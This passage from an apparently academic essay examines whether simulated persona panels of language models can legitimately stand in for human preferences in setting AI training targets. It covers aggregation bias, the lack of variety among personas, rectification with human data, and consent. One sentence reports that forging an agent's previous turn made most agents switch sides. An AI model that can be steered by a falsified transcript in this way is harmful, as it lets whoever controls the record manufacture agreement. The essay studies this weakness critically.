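where s̄ is the average of the sᵢ. If every sᵢ is 0.6, the default has 40% of the weight, as if the language model itself held 80 of the 200 seats. If the prompt captures 0.8 of some people and 0.4 of others, the first group has twice the weight of the second, although the developer counted every persona equally.

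The default can even reverse a preference that all the real people share. Suppose everyone prefers x to y by 0.2 and the default favors y over x by 0.5. If sᵢ is 0.6 for every persona, each persona prefers y by 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.08. A developer who applied the Pareto condition to the panel would then rank y above x, which violates the condition for the population.

Real personas probably don't follow this formula exactly, but several results suggest a similar pattern. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. On average, the twins' answers differed by 0.18 of the scale from those of a model that knew nothing about the person, and by 0.25 from the person's own. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, so those people's preferences may well count for more in the mean.

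In the Korean study, two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options 4% to 8% of the time. Two personas matched in the same way did so 46% to 47% of the time. When a dissenter's persona gives the usual answer for her group, her weight in the average goes to the people she disagrees with.

*The Deliberative Deficit* finds a similar lack of variety in simulated citizens' assemblies, across 1,980 runs on 12 topics that real assemblies had discussed. Before any discussion, the average distance between two agents' survey answers was about 6.5, compared with 18.8 between two human members. Mixing models from different companies raised it only to 9.5. These agents had no personas. When a small pilot added personas through prompts describing five clusters of real members' views, the distance rose from 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human figure.

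So a developer can make a panel more varied by prompting for variety, but the right amount is hard to judge. Five sharply drawn types may exaggerate disagreement, while 640 census profiles understate it. The added variety also did not make the discussions more lifelike. In human assemblies, people's policy preferences moved closer together, whereas the personas came to agree more about the relevant considerations but not about what to do.

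### How much can human data help?

A developer could check the panel against real people on every question where the personas agree, before using the Pareto condition to settle the ranking. This takes few people. If 39% of the public disagrees with the panel, there is less than a 1% chance that ten randomly chosen people would all side with it. A random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one member of a 5% minority.

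Correcting the mean is harder. One method, called rectification, combines simulated answers with a few human ones. The developer starts with the mean of the human answers and adjusts it for how typical those people's twins are of all the twins. If r is the correlation between people and their twins, the best such adjustment makes m human answers as informative as

$$\frac{m}{1-r^2}$$

human answers without twins. At the average correlation that Peng and colleagues found, 0.2, asking 100 people and adding an unlimited supply of twins is worth about as much as asking 104 people. At a correlation of 0.9, it would be worth asking 526. Twins this weak therefore add little to a survey that the developer can actually carry out.

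Better information about people improves the simulations when it is relevant. Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write personas from film reviews, shopping histories and survey answers. They measured the share of simulated answers that would have to change to match the real distribution for a group, such as people aged 30 to 49. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, this share was 15.1% for a prompt that gave only one fact, such as the person's age. Personas from shopping histories and film reviews did slightly worse, at 16.3% and 16.9%.

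Some of the error arose because the model guessed people's demographics from their behaviour and put some personas in the wrong group. Using the true demographics reduced the error. Personas did best when Lee and colleagues built them from the true demographics and answers to 80% of the questions in the same survey. In three trials on the remaining questions, the error averaged 13.4%, compared with 14.9% for the one-fact prompt, and the improvement was largest for small groups. The overall improvement is modest, and the developer must already have surveyed the population to get it.

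A model can also start from a real result and predict only how each group differs from it. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, trained a model to do this on more than 12 million published group results from about 40 countries. Given the national answer to a question, the model correctly predicted whether a group was above or below that answer 84% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 scored 83% and 81%, and a simple statistical model scored 77%.

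This is the most favourable recent evidence, and it contrasts with the Korean study, where GPT-6-sol's personas matched the direction of group differences in only 49 of 110 comparisons. Imam's model may do better because it has the national answer, which also accounts for most of its accuracy. On new questions, almost all from surveys like those in the training data, the model misplaced 4.5% of answers on average, but using the national figure for every group misplaced only 5.6%. Imam founded the company that sells the model and hasn't released its data, so others can't yet reproduce the results.

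*Beyond the Mean* (2026) compares prompting, rectification and fine-tuning on a survey about COVID-19 misinformation, and finds that fine-tuning on a small human pilot sample gives the best balance between different kinds of accuracy. Accuracy still varies between subgroups, so a correction for the whole panel could leave some people badly represented.

A persona can sound exactly like a councillor and still vote differently, so lifelike speech is poor evidence that agreement among personas carries the authority of agreement among people. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) fine-tuned models on transcripts of court hearings, school board meetings and council sessions. A classifier then accepted between 53% and 61% of the simulated remarks as the intended speaker's, up from between 26% and 38%, and human judges often couldn't tell simulated excerpts from real ones.

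### Can a simulated agreement bind anyone?

Suppose the instrument became so accurate that a persona nearly always predicted what the real nurse would say. Her complaint about being overruled would then have a sound factual basis, but she still wouldn't have agreed to anything.

We sometimes act on what a person would agree to. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who would agree to the operation, because the patient can't answer, the operation can't wait, and the patient can hold the surgeon to account afterwards. A developer training an AI model, however, has time to ask people. A reliable prediction that someone would accept certain terms is a good reason to offer them those terms, but not to treat the terms as accepted.

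When real people agree, they also know what they have said and can take it back. Agents in the nuclear simulation lacked this protection. When the researchers presented an argument against an agent's position as something the agent had said in its previous turn, 81% to 93% of the agents switched sides, depending on the model. Whoever controls the transcript can therefore make the agents agree.

Whether people have something at stake may also matter. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026) asked paid online participants for feedback on a project in a fictional city, and most were positive. Lausanne residents who commented on newspaper articles about the real project behind the study took a very different tone. These commenters aren't a random sample, but the study's participants, like personas, would never have to live with the project.

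A developer can fairly reply that every training target is chosen on behalf of absent people. A few thousand raters, or a company's staff drafting principles, decide how a model will treat millions of users who never consented to either arrangement. Requiring everyone's consent would rule out every target, including those that developers use now. A persona panel may be easier to criticise, because the developer can publish the profiles, prompts and answers, and outsiders can compare them with surveys. The polling company Gallup is already independently checking simulated responses from the start-up Simile in this way, as Marlar and Ritter describe in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*.

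But the reply gives a panel the same status as raters and written principles. It doesn't give agreement among personas the authority that the Pareto principle gives to agreement among people. The developer has to defend the target as a good estimate, openly made, and should be ready to drop a unanimous answer when real people reject it. It would also be false to report that "two hundred citizens agreed", and that claim is harder to argue with than the accurate one, "our model predicts that people would agree".

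### Showing the range of views

Some researchers use simulated people to display disagreement instead of averaging it. *Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2024) presents a system in which personas discuss a question under rules that the user sets. In three experiments with real audiences, people preferred the output of a simulated focus group to the model's ordinary answer in 75% of trials. *The Empty Chair* (2025) describes a real assembly of 19 students on campus sustainability. University staff and lecturers weren't there, so a language model suggested what people in those roles might say, but the students kept the power to decide.

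An inaccurate persona does less harm in this role, because people can dismiss a bad argument more easily than they can correct a biased mean. *The Deliberative Deficit* still cautions that a model standing in for absent people may not weigh considerations as they would. But it accepts language models as tools that support human reasoning, and the Korean study likewise suggests using simulated discussions to bring out arguments.

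*For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice* proposes that when a user asks a chat assistant a contested moral or political question, the assistant should consult simulated members of a suitable population, combine their views in its reply and show whom it consulted. The aim is to help users form their own opinions. Kraiczy and colleagues point out that current models often don't make clear whose viewpoints they represent.

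*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for choosing a small set of simulated answers that represents people in proportion to their numbers. Suppose ten answers must represent 200 people. Each person gets a budget of 1, and each answer costs 200/10 = 20. The algorithm first counts people as supporters of an answer only if they like it very much, then gradually lowers that threshold. Whenever an answer's supporters have at least 20 left between them, they buy it. Forty people with the same outlook can therefore pay for two of the ten answers, even if the other 160 dislike both.

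This avoids averaging, and a minority is still represented without having to outweigh anyone. It still requires comparisons between people, since the same threshold applies to everybody. The method also can't recover opinions that are missing from the simulations. Kraiczy and colleagues prove that a random sample of about 9,000 people can approximately represent 8 billion, but the guarantee for real people weakens as the simulations become less faithful. Their experiments measure only how well the chosen answers represent the simulated people. If all the personas favour flexible work, none of the ten answers will represent the 39% of people who would rather have higher leave benefits.

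A model that has to act also needs a target, which a set of ten answers doesn't provide. Ten answers suit a user who wants to think about a carbon tax, but an AI agent choosing between a cheaper supplier and a cleaner one needs some way to rank them.
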